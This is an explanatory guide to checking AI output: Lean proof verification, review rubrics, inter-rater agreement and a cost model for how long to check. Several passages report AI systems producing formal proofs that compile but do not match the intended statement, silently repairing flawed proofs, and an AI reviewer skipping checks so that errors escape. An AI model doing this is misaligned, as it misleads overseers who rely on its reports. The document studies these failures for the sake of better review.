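Medical researchers call it incorporation bias when the test being evaluated is also part of the reference standard. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and a new blood test detects 70 of them, a true sensitivity of 70%. A panel of doctors decides who has the disease, and counts a positive blood test as evidence. The panel diagnoses all 70 of those patients but only 10 of the 30 whom the blood test missed. The test then appears to have found 70 of 80 patients, a sensitivity of 87.5%. The other 20 are left out of the calculation because the panel relied partly on the blood test to decide who had the disease.

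In document review, the plainest case is to ask the model that wrote the brief whether its figures are right. If it confused two columns the first time, it may do so again, and its earlier answer is usually still in the conversation. A changed answer is useful, since the two versions cannot both be right. A repeated one is weak evidence. The same problem arises when an AI system writes both a program and the tests for it, or when the web page that a reviewer consults turns out to be a summary by the same model. (A different model may share the first one's errors, which the section on AI reviewers takes up.)

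In Zhang and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5 both produced translations and carried out the first stage of the review that classified rejected ones. With a second model checking each verdict, the review found real errors in 3 of 29 rejected translations from Opus and 1 of 25 from GPT-6 Astra. These results don't suggest that Opus was lenient toward its own work, but the numbers are too small to rule this out. The researchers also had evidence that did not depend on any reviewer. A proof checker showed that the two translations in each of nine pairs were equivalent, although an AI judge had graded them differently.

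Even without using AI, a reviewer can let the output influence the standard it is checked against. The brief gives 70% for 2023. A reviewer who searches the filing for "70%" will find it in the 2022 column and may take the claim as confirmed. *STARD 2015* guards against this in medicine with an item on whether the people who assessed the reference standard knew the new test's result. The equivalent for the brief is to copy the 2023 figure from the filing before looking at the brief's figure.

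### Mathematics and the proof checker Lean

Mathematics has the strictest of these standards, and AI systems now write proofs faster than people can read them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for the proof checker Lean. None of the withdrawn ones did, as *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean.

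Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel does the checking. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, notes from a lecture at MIT, explain that this suits AI because only the kernel has to be trustworthy, and the proof can come from anywhere. If a sign error breaks an argument, the kernel will reject it, however well the paper reads.

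Lean's kernel cannot check whether a theorem is the one someone meant to state. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, states this limit explicitly. Xena illustrates it with Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. If someone writes this in Lean for all natural numbers, the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

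Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would find that slip, because a false statement has no proof. Slips that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) compares three formal versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. One is faithful, one is false because it allows the set to be empty, and one is trivially true because it holds whenever one picks the same point twice. Lean would accept a proof of the third version, even though it would establish nothing about maxima. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) lists cruder failures that also compile: an empty file, a definition that is just the word "True", and a theorem with half its statement missing.

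According to Xena, the Lean code for about 38 of the 290 theorems in the OpenAI release does not state the main theorem of the paper it accompanies. OpenAI presents one paper as a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only one of the paper's corollaries, so the code does not prove the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

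Zhang and colleagues measured how often such mismatches occur. They gave AI systems 227 statements from university textbooks to translate into Lean, without proofs. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could run Lean and revise its work, produced 198 translations that compiled. Human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of these, or 27%, did not match the original. In a simpler version of the agent, access to Lean's error messages raised the number of compiling translations from 54 to 203 and the number that two AI judges accepted as faithful from 45 to 127. But the number that compiled and failed the judges' check also rose, from 9 to 76. The error messages helped the agent produce translations that Lean would accept, even when they did not match the textbook.

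Newer models do much better. About 95% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 compiled, and the review found only four real errors among the 54 that the AI judge rejected. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training, so the true error rate is uncertain. Research mathematics is also harder to state formally than a textbook theorem. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture currently needs over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard library. The meaning of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formally proved, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these definitions, and considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, because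 most wrong definitions would probably make the theorem false and so unprovable, but it offers little protection against a wrong definition that makes the theorem easier to prove.

A Lean proof also does not show whether the proof in the paper is right. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the original expression is 1 and the factored one is −1. They then asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a correct proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean confirmed the theorem, which is true, but anyone who took this as a check of the written argument would have been misled.

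Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. In one lemma, the paper's bound requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five, so its bound is weaker. They accept that the Lean code proves the main theorem and do not claim that the paper's argument is wrong, but they argue that the code cannot be used to confirm that argument.

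The effect is strongest where the original contains errors. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the system had repaired the student's mistake because the step would not compile otherwise. A teacher who relied on the translation would have missed those mistakes.

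The Lean manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones and recommends the tool comparator for checking both. A person first writes a "challenge" file that contains the theorem without a proof. The AI system then submits its solution, and comparator checks that the statement and every definition behind it match the challenge exactly, that the proof uses no unapproved assumptions, and that the kernel accepts it. Several independently written kernels can check the same proof. The reviewer sets the standard in advance, and the AI system has no control over it. The manual lists human error in the challenge file among the remaining risks.

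Even the kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers fixed it within an hour of the report, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Mismatches between the formal and the written statement seem to be far more common. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's audit of the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

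This standard has become much easier to use. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model formally verify their own results. Very large proofs still take a lot of computing power to check. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines of code exhausted his computer's memory, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. Someone who can read the formal statement must also still take the time to judge whether it is the right one.

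### Where no standard exists

Reviewers have no standard they can apply today to forecasts, advice or matters of taste, but most of these contain parts that can be checked against one. Suppose the brief ends by predicting that the main region's share of revenue will recover to 72% next year, advising the client to buy shares, and calling the company's strategy compelling.

The reviewer can look up the current share that the prediction starts from and, if it also relies on a new contract, confirm that the contract exists. The reviewer can also use the software engineers' method of checking properties that any sound forecast must have. For example, the predicted regional shares must add up to 100%, and assuming faster growth in the main region should not lower its predicted share. The reviewer can't yet check whether the share will reach 72%, but the forecast should give a figure and a date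 so that it can later be proved wrong.

The advice to buy depends on those facts, the share price, and how much risk the client is willing to take. A reviewer can check the price and ask whether the brief left out a lawsuit or a large debt. Weighing the risks takes judgement, so the document should label the result as a judgement and name the person who made it. Whether the strategy is "compelling" is a matter of taste, but a reviewer can still check whether the brief describes it accurately.

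"Judgement" and "not verified" should be separate labels. A claim is "not verified" if a standard exists but nobody has checked the claim against it yet. A judgement can't be settled by looking something up, and a reader who disagrees with it needs to see the reasons. These labels may or may not make readers more careful, but they give reviewers somewhere to record doubt. Participants in the film experiments largely stopped expressing doubt once an AI answer was available.

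## Writing criteria that reviewers apply the same way

A reviewer who has chosen a company's filings as the reference standard still has to decide what counts as a match. Two people told to check that "the summary is accurate" might reach different verdicts from the same filing. One might accept "about $550 million" for $546 million while the other rejects it, or only one might think that leaving out a lawsuit makes a summary inaccurate. Written criteria let reviewers settle such questions before anyone reads the output.

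### Eight criteria for one brief

If the brief covers a company's 2023 results and ends by advising a client whether to buy its shares, the criterion "The summary is accurate" could become the eight conditions below. The thresholds are examples, and a client with more at stake might want stricter ones.

| | Condition | Source | Tolerance | Pass rule | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each reported amount matches the filing for the company and period named | Financial statements, 2023 annual report | Rounding to the digits shown | No mismatch | Critical |
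| 2 | Each share, margin or growth rate matches the reviewer's own calculation | Same statements; regional revenue by customer location | 0.5 percentage points | No mismatch | Critical |
| 3 | Each "rose" or "fell" has the right direction | Both years' columns | None | No mismatch | Critical |
| 4 | Each amount comes from the latest version filed by the brief's date | SEC list of the company's filings | None | No outdated amount | Major |
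| 5 | The cited passage supports each statement credited to management | The passage itself | Paraphrase, but no dropped qualification | No unsupported statement | Major |
| 6 | The brief mentions each lawsuit, debt due within a year and sale of a business | A list the reviewer makes from the filing before reading the brief | Items under 5% of revenue ($42 million) | No listed item missing | Critical |
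| 7 | The brief leaves out no other fact that would change the advice | The whole filing | The reviewer must name the fact and the page | No such fact found | Critical, if a second reader agrees |
| 8 | Each amount has a currency and a unit | The brief | None | At most two missing | Minor |

Swapping the percentages turned a fall from 70% to 65% into a rise, so the brief fails criteria 2 and 3. It would still fail criterion 3 if it gave no figures and said only that the region had become more important.

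A tolerance of 5% can be too loose to catch a wrong figure. In an experiment with a similar brief, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used five kinds of planted error: a figure from an old period, a year-to-date figure in place of a quarterly one, another company's figure, two transposed digits, and a ratio with the wrong numerator. A 5% tolerance would miss the transposition between $546 million and $564 million, because the second figure is only 3.3% larger. Requiring figures to match when rounded to the digits shown would catch it.

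Severity matters because a good score on minor points can hide a fatal error. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes an exam for Poland's public-procurement appeals board. An AI grader that had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Under the rule for the brief, one critical failure is enough to send it back, however many other criteria it meets. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians also rated the severity of errors they found in AI-drafted notes, scoring from 0 to 5 how much harm each could do to the patient if nobody corrected it.

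Two of the eight criteria concern omissions, which are easy to miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and all seven they missed were deletions. Criterion 6 covers foreseeable omissions, and criterion 7 covers the rest. Criterion 7 is vague, but some evidence supports keeping an open question like it. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, had AI judges grade security reports, 12 of which left out a real weakness that the criteria's author had not anticipated. When the criteria included an open question about other weaknesses, the judge caught all 12 omissions. An AI system then revised the criteria without seeing any correct verdicts, and it nearly always removed the question, once calling it "vague". With the question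 removed, the judge caught only three of the 12 omissions in one run and one in another.

Each criterion should contain a single condition. If a criterion requires figures to be "correct and clearly labelled", it is unclear whether a correct figure with no label passes. Reviewers also need access to the evidence required to judge each criterion. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) discarded about 6% of the criteria they had collected from other datasets as ambiguous or unverifiable. One of the discarded criteria required the "most up-to-date" information without fixing a date, which is why criterion 4 refers to the date of the brief.

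### Testing the wording with two reviewers

The simplest way to test a criterion is to have two people apply it independently to the same outputs. Suppose an early version of criterion 6 said that the brief "mentions all important lawsuits and debts", and reviewers A and B applied it to 100 briefs.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| **A fails** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
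| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 85 of the 100 briefs, which sounds good. But both pass most briefs, so they would often agree even if they gave their verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person passes a brief. By chance, both would pass a brief in 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of cases and both would fail it in 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%, so pₑ is 0.78. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

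Kappa depends on how many outputs fail. If A and B had both passed 45 briefs, both failed 40 and disagreed on the same 15, they would still agree on 85%, but kappa would be 0.70. The test therefore needs a reasonable number of bad outputs, and any report of kappa should include the table.

The 15 disagreements are more useful than the number. If B failed ten briefs for leaving out small lawsuits that A considered unimportant, the word "important" is too vague, and replacing it with a threshold of 5% of revenue would fix the problem. The two reviewers should then test the new wording on briefs they have not seen, because they wrote it to resolve the old cases.

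In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a test like this at Google. Three of the researchers judged whether 52 AI-written fixes for five software bugs were valid, each using their own written criteria. Their kappa, in a version for more than two people, was only 0.31. They disagreed, for example, about what had caused the bug and whether a fix could include unnecessary changes. When two of them used the same criteria, kappa was between 0.53 and 0.84. When one person judged the same fixes with two different sets of criteria, it was only 0.35 to 0.49, so much of the disagreement came from the criteria. The three then agreed on a template with the cause of the bug, a list of requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. Three newcomers who used criteria written to this template reached a kappa of 0.66. These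 numbers are rough because the test covered only five bugs.

van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, used disagreements between people and AI systems to rewrite a checklist for statistical studies. One item concerned whether a study reported group sizes for all the models it had tested. The AI systems often answered yes when the study gave sizes for only some of them, while the human experts answered no. The researchers split the item in two, one for the final model and one for all models. After this and other changes, kappa among five AI systems and one human expert rose from 0.41 to 0.60 on the same set of studies. Some of that gain probably came from dropping four troublesome items altogether, and the researchers did not test whether two people would agree more often.

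Agreement can be high even when the verdicts are wrong. If two reviewers search the filing for "70%" and stop at the 2022 column, they will agree with each other and miss the error.

### More criteria can mean more false alarms

Asgari and colleagues tested the effect of adding more criteria, using RAGTruth, a collection of AI-written answers and summaries in which people have marked statements that the source does not support. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge 160 responses, half of them faithful to their sources. The model either gave a free-form verdict or answered 3, 6 or 10 general yes/no questions about faithfulness, rejecting a response if any answer was no.

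| | Faithful responses passed | False alarm rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form verdict | 80.6% | 19.4% | 88.1% |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 22.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 44.4% | 96.2% |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 58.8% | 95.0% |

The first three checks caught enough extra errors to justify the false alarms they raised, but the last four added no benefit. Wrong outputs are usually rarer in practice than in this test, so the checks would raise more false alarms for each extra error they caught. If 10 of 200 responses were unfaithful, the ten checks would catch on average 0.7 more errors than a free-form verdict and raise about 75 more false alarms.

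Part of the reason is that wrong failures add up across criteria. If each of ten criteria wrongly fails 5% of good outputs, and these mistakes are independent, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of good outputs pass all ten, even though each criterion looks reasonable on its own. Some of the checks on RAGTruth wrongly failed good outputs far more often. One check, which ruled out conclusions and generalizations beyond what the source directly supports, failed more than half of the 40 faithful answers to questions. Answering a question from several passages usually takes some light inference, which the human annotators had accepted.

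The number of criteria matters less than what they require. In the experiment with security reports, increasing the number of hand-written checks from two to four to six raised the catch rate from 52% to 74% to 100%, while 95.8% of correct reports kept passing. The researchers wrote those checks knowing which flaws they had planted, so the 100% catch rate is weak evidence of how the checks would perform in ordinary use. Twelve checks written by an AI system also caught every flaw but passed only 4.2% of correct reports, mostly because they required unrequested content such as recommendations.

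A reviewer can find such criteria by trying them on outputs already known to be good. On RAGTruth, the researchers gave the AI that wrote the ten checks 48 responses with the human verdicts and had it reword the checks. On a separate set of responses, the share of faithful ones that passed rose from 42.9% to 71.4%, while the catch rate barely changed (91.1% to 89.3%). A reviewer can also reject an output only if it fails at least two criteria. With one set of AI-written checks for security reports, this rule raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. The rule also lets through any error that only one criterion detects, so it suits minor criteria better than critical ones.

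All the judges in these experiments were Claude models. The arithmetic also applies to human reviewers who reject an output for a single failed criterion, as long as the false alarms are spread over different outputs. But people may apply a checklist less literally, as the AI judge did when it received the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave an overall verdict. It then passed 75.0% of faithful responses. People might also get tired of a long list and start ticking boxes without checking, which the experiments could not show.

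### Who should write the criteria

AI systems can draft sets of criteria, known as rubrics, in seconds, but the drafts may be poor. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges 1,147 pairs of responses and measured how often they picked the one that people preferred. Each judge was tested with its own criteria and with criteria that experts had written from the instruction alone, before seeing any response. Across seven models, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the experts' criteria, and the average gain was 26 points. DeepSeek-v3.2's accuracy, for instance, rose from 57.8% to 84.9%. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a review of research on rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), cites this result as an average improvement of 27%, a figure that refers to percentage points.

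One instruction was to write a program to convert database queries from one language to another and "to handle all the cases", which is not realistic. The human-written criteria required the response to acknowledge that it was unrealistic. The AI-written criteria required particular software libraries and were written as if full conversion were possible, so the judge preferred a response that falsely claimed to cover every case.

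Zhang, Zhou and colleagues deliberately favored difficult pairs, including ones in which the worse response was longer or better formatted, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary work. It may also have closed since then, because *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a method that learns its criteria from difficult pairs of responses and comes within 0.3 points of the human-written criteria on the same test, where the gap had been 24.1 points. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), people compared three sets of criteria for the same questions and preferred the human-written set least. It won 28% of its matches, against 40% for a standard AI-written set and 70% for the researchers' own method. That comparison was about coverage and usability, and a set of criteria can do well on both without helping a judge reach the right verdict.

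A sensible compromise for document review is to have an AI system write a draft and a person who knows the document's purpose correct it. Shi and colleagues did this for 50 software bugs, and 44 of the drafts needed changes. The median change was 276 characters, in drafts of about 2,000.

### Evidence from human reviewers

Most of these results concern agreement between reviewers or the accuracy of AI judges. There is very little evidence on whether written criteria help people find errors in AI output.

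The closest test is in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half the participants also received lists of points to look into. For a choice between two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral, the list suggested looking up the exact meaning of each verb. Doing so would have settled the question, but across the experiment, participants with lists did not answer significantly more questions correctly than those without. The experiment was large enough to detect a gain of about four questions in 48, but could have missed a smaller one. The lists were also weaker than proper criteria.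 GPT-4 had written them, they had no pass rules, and for the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts often considered fewer than half of the points helpful.

Two smaller studies are more encouraging. In *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026), 16 people filtered out distorted claims better when a tool prompted them to check a text line by line, though this took more time and effort. In the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, scientists also noticed more invented citations when they used a list of questions, but they always used it on their second look.

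Criteria may be a poor tool for judging overall quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers assess legal documents that the researchers had generated with AI at three levels of quality. The lawyers either scored each document against expert-written criteria or compared two documents and chose the better one. Rankings based on the scores had an average correlation of 0.150 with the intended order, compared with 0.908 for rankings based on the comparisons, and scoring took more than twice as long. The better documents were usually longer, and the researchers estimate that length accounts for about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for them. The experiment tested how well people rank documents, not how well they find errors such as a wrong figure.

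No study described here compared how many known errors reviewers with precise criteria and reviewers with none found in the same documents. The case for criteria in document review therefore rests mainly on consistency and on having a record of what someone checked.

### When the standard itself makes mistakes

Criteria can be no better than the standard they are based on, and an imperfect standard also distorts any measurement of the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 items, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewer's true catch rate is 80% and false alarm rate is 10%. A manager measures the reviewer against a standard that labels 90% of the wrong items and 5% of the right items as wrong. The reviewer's mistakes are independent of the standard's.

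| Item | Verdict of the standard | Number | Flagged by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 72 |
| Right | Wrong | 45 | 4.5 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 8 |
| Right | Right | 855 | 85.5 |

Under the standard, 90 + 45 = 135 items count as wrong, and the reviewer flags 76.5 of them. The apparent catch rate is therefore 76.5 / 135, or about 57%, although the true rate is 80%. It is too low because a third of the items counted as wrong are actually right, and the reviewer correctly accepts most of those. The apparent false alarm rate is 93.5 / 865, or 10.8%, which is close to the true rate.

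The distortion grows as errors become rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 items were wrong, the same reviewer would appear to catch just 29% of errors. Mistakes that the reviewer shares with the standard can instead raise the apparent catch rate. In the original example, it would be 87% if the reviewer also flagged all 45 correct items wrongly marked as errors in the standard, perhaps because both relied on the same outdated filing.

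One remedy is to recheck the items on which the reviewer and the standard disagree, about 152 in this example. If an expert settles all of them correctly, the apparent catch rate becomes 82%. This rate is slightly too high because the recheck misses cases where the reviewer and the standard made the same mistake. Also rechecking a random sample of the agreements would show how common these shared mistakes are.

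This kind of adjudication also improves the standard before anyone uses it. Peng and colleagues had two groups of people independently judge whether AI outputs met 2,458 criteria. The groups agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.808, and the researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence. Ideally, the person who settles a disagreement doesn't know who gave which verdict.

A composite standard combines two or more imperfect standards under a rule fixed in advance. If the manager had two independent standards, each as good as the one above, and counted an item as wrong only when it failed both, the apparent catch rate would be 78%, but 19 of the 100 wrong items would be missed. Counting an item as wrong when it failed either standard would lower the apparent rate to 47%, because the false positives from both standards would be included. For the company brief, the two standards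 might be the percentage printed in the filing and the reviewer's own calculation from the underlying amounts. These are not fully independent, since an error in the filing's revenue table could affect both.

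## Deciding how much to check

The criteria define what counts as an error in the company brief, but not how long a reviewer should look for one. Looking up all 200 claims could take most of a working day, while reading the brief for sense takes a few minutes. In *Counting the Bandages*, the independent researcher Solomon Lijo works out when to stop checking, using a theory of search that Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy during the Second World War.

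### Checking as a search with a cost

Suppose an AI system writes a draft that has a probability q of containing an error, and a reviewer checks it for V minutes. If there is an error, the chance of finding it in that time is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time, in minutes, that a reviewer takes to find an existing error. (It is unrelated to Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement.) If κ is 5, the reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the error within five minutes and an 86% chance within ten. The formula describes a reviewer who searches steadily without getting a better idea of where the error is.

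An error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair. An escaped error costs c minutes later on, often of someone else's time, so finding it saves c − R minutes. In the first minute, the chance of finding an error is about q/κ, and that minute saves q(c − R)/κ minutes on average. It is worth spending only if the saving is more than one minute, which means that q must be above the threshold

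q† = κ / (c − R)

Above the threshold, the reviewer should continue until another minute would save only a minute. That point comes after

V* = κ ln(q/q†)

minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, or ten hours. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table applies the formulas to five error rates.

| Share of drafts with an error (q) | Best checking time | Share of errors found | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts |
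|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 8.5 |

### Better AI systems and cheaper checking

The number of escaped errors is the same in every row where the reviewer checks at all. Cutting the AI system's error rate from 30% to 1% saves the reviewer 17 minutes per draft, but just as many wrong drafts reach the client. The reviewer stops when the remaining risk is no longer worth another minute of checking, and that level of risk depends on κ, c and R, not on how good the draft was to begin with. A better system reduces escaped errors only once its error rate is below the threshold.

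Faster checking does reduce the number of drafts that reach the client with an error. If links from each figure to the right line of the filing (covered in the section on what to show the reviewer) halved κ to 2.5 minutes, the threshold would fall to 0.42%, and 4.2 drafts per 1,000 would reach the client with an error. For drafts with a 10% error rate, the best checking time would also fall, from 12.3 to 7.9 minutes. Close to the threshold, the best time would rise, because some checking that was not worthwhile before would become so. At a 1% error rate, it would go from 0.8 to 2.1 minutes.

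These results assume a reviewer who knows the error rate and minimises total time, including time later lost to escaped errors. A reviewer who spent 12 minutes on every draft would let fewer errors through as the AI system improved. Lijo lists the constant number of escaped errors as a prediction, which nobody has tested on people.

### Underestimating the error rate

Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error, but the reviewer believes only 1% do. The reviewer then checks for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and finds 15% of the errors instead of 92%. This saves about 12 minutes per draft on checking and repairs, but the extra errors that escape turn the saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold checks for too long, but the net loss is only about 7 minutes per draft. When the error rate is uncertain, it is therefore safer to assume a high one.

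Lijo tested how underestimation affects an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer received briefs that each contained nine figures from SEC filings, and it could look up the figures one at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each escaped error as 10 hours lost, so looking up all nine figures would save time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error (27 minutes / 600 minutes).

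In one part of the experiment, 30% of the 40 briefs contained a wrong figure. When told the true rate, the AI reviewer let no errors through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures on average, and a wrong figure escaped in 22.5% of the briefs. Based on the stated times for lookups and escaped errors, it saved 21 minutes per brief on lookups but lost 135 minutes per brief to escaped errors.

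The AI reviewer failed because it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs. Whenever it did look up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Another version of the instructions added a warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

This was a small experiment on one AI system whose instructions stated all the costs, so it is weak evidence about people. The system also didn't follow the formula for checking time. Under the formula, the amount of checking increases gradually with the error rate. But in the part of the experiment where the instructions always gave the true error rate, 96% of the system's reviews covered either every figure or none.

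### Where the search model breaks down

The model assumes that each draft contains at most one error that matters. A brief with 200 claims and a 5% error rate contains about ten errors. If each missed error does separate harm, the formulas still work with the expected number of errors in place of q. But if one wrong figure is enough to discredit the whole brief, finding nine of the ten errors achieves little.

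The formula for finding errors also describes a search that never quite ends, but a reviewer who looks up claims in order reaches the last one. The same reasoning gives a simpler rule for that kind of check. A claim is worth looking up if its chance of being wrong, multiplied by c − R, is more than the minutes the lookup takes. With a one-minute lookup and Lijo's figures, that means any claim with more than a 1 in 590 chance of being wrong. At a 5% error rate, all 200 claims qualify.

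Errors also cluster. In the audit of loan covenants described earlier, all 16 missed thresholds came from one rule in the software. A reviewer who finds that the brief took one figure from the wrong column should check every other figure from that table, even if the planned time has run out. In the model, the reviewer sets the checking time in advance and doesn't adjust it based on what the check finds.

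The largest practical difficulty is that few people know c, the loss from an escaped error. A wrong guess has little effect on the best checking time, which depends on the logarithm of c. If c were 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the best time for a draft with a 10% error rate would rise from about 12 to 24 minutes. But the threshold for checking at all would fall from 0.85% to 0.083%, so someone who guessed too low could easily skip checking when it was needed.

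People who pass on AI output may also underestimate c because they do not bear it themselves. *AI Debt* describes unverified output as a debt that often falls on someone other than the person who incurred it. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* cites a study of "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to correct it. About 40% of it passed between colleagues at the same level, and 18% went from employees to their managers.

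A reviewer also cannot estimate κ from the length of a document, since a one-line derivation may take longer to check than ten pages of background. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on AI in research, argues that evaluation time depends on how novel the output is, what evidence is available, how much the reviewer knows and what is at stake.

Lijo also tried other formulas for how quickly a reviewer finds errors. The exact checking times changed, but underestimating the error rate never led to more checking or fewer escaped errors, so the direction of the advice is more reliable than the specific times.

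### Full checking, a sample or none

Reviewers can apply this reasoning without exact values for κ and c if they sort outputs by the harm a missed error would do and the error rate measured for the same AI system on the same kind of task. The harm depends on who will act on the output, how many people will use it and whether they could undo the result. If no one has measured the error rate, reviewers should treat it as high.

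| Harm from an escaped error | Error rate high or unknown | Error rate measured and low |
|---|---|---|
| Severe or hard to undo, as in a brief that guides an investment | Check every claim that matters | Check every claim that matters |
| Moderate, as in an internal report that would need hours of rework | Check every claim that matters | Check a stratified random sample |
| Slight, as in notes for the reader's own use | Check a stratified random sample | Check none, apart from an occasional audit |

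To draw a stratified random sample, the reviewer divides the outputs into groups that probably differ in error rate or in the harm an error would cause, then picks some at random from each. For a batch of company briefs, the groups might be briefs on banks, on manufacturers and on companies that recently restated their accounts. Within a long document, they might be figures, quotations and citations. The choice within each group should be random because a reviewer's doubts are a weak guide to where the errors are.

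In *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research*, Gogovi (2026) has students at Lehigh University check every reference that a general-purpose chatbot produces from memory, because Gogovi puts the rate of invented details at 30–50%. When a tool extracts information directly from a paper, the students check a stratified sample of 25%. The distinction is sensible, although the 30–50% figure may be too high for current systems that search for their sources.

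A fixed percentage is a poor way to set sample size, however. If a reviewer checks 10 of 40 extractions and all 10 are correct, as many as nine of the 40 could still be wrong, at a 95% confidence level. If the reviewer checks 300 of 1,200 and all are correct, only about ten of the 1,200 could be wrong. Both samples cover 25% of the batch, but the upper limit on the error rate is above 20% in the small batch and below 1% in the large one.

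If the sample contains an error, the reviewer should find out what caused it and check the rest of the group the sample came from. Correcting only the sampled outputs would leave any errors in the others uncorrected.

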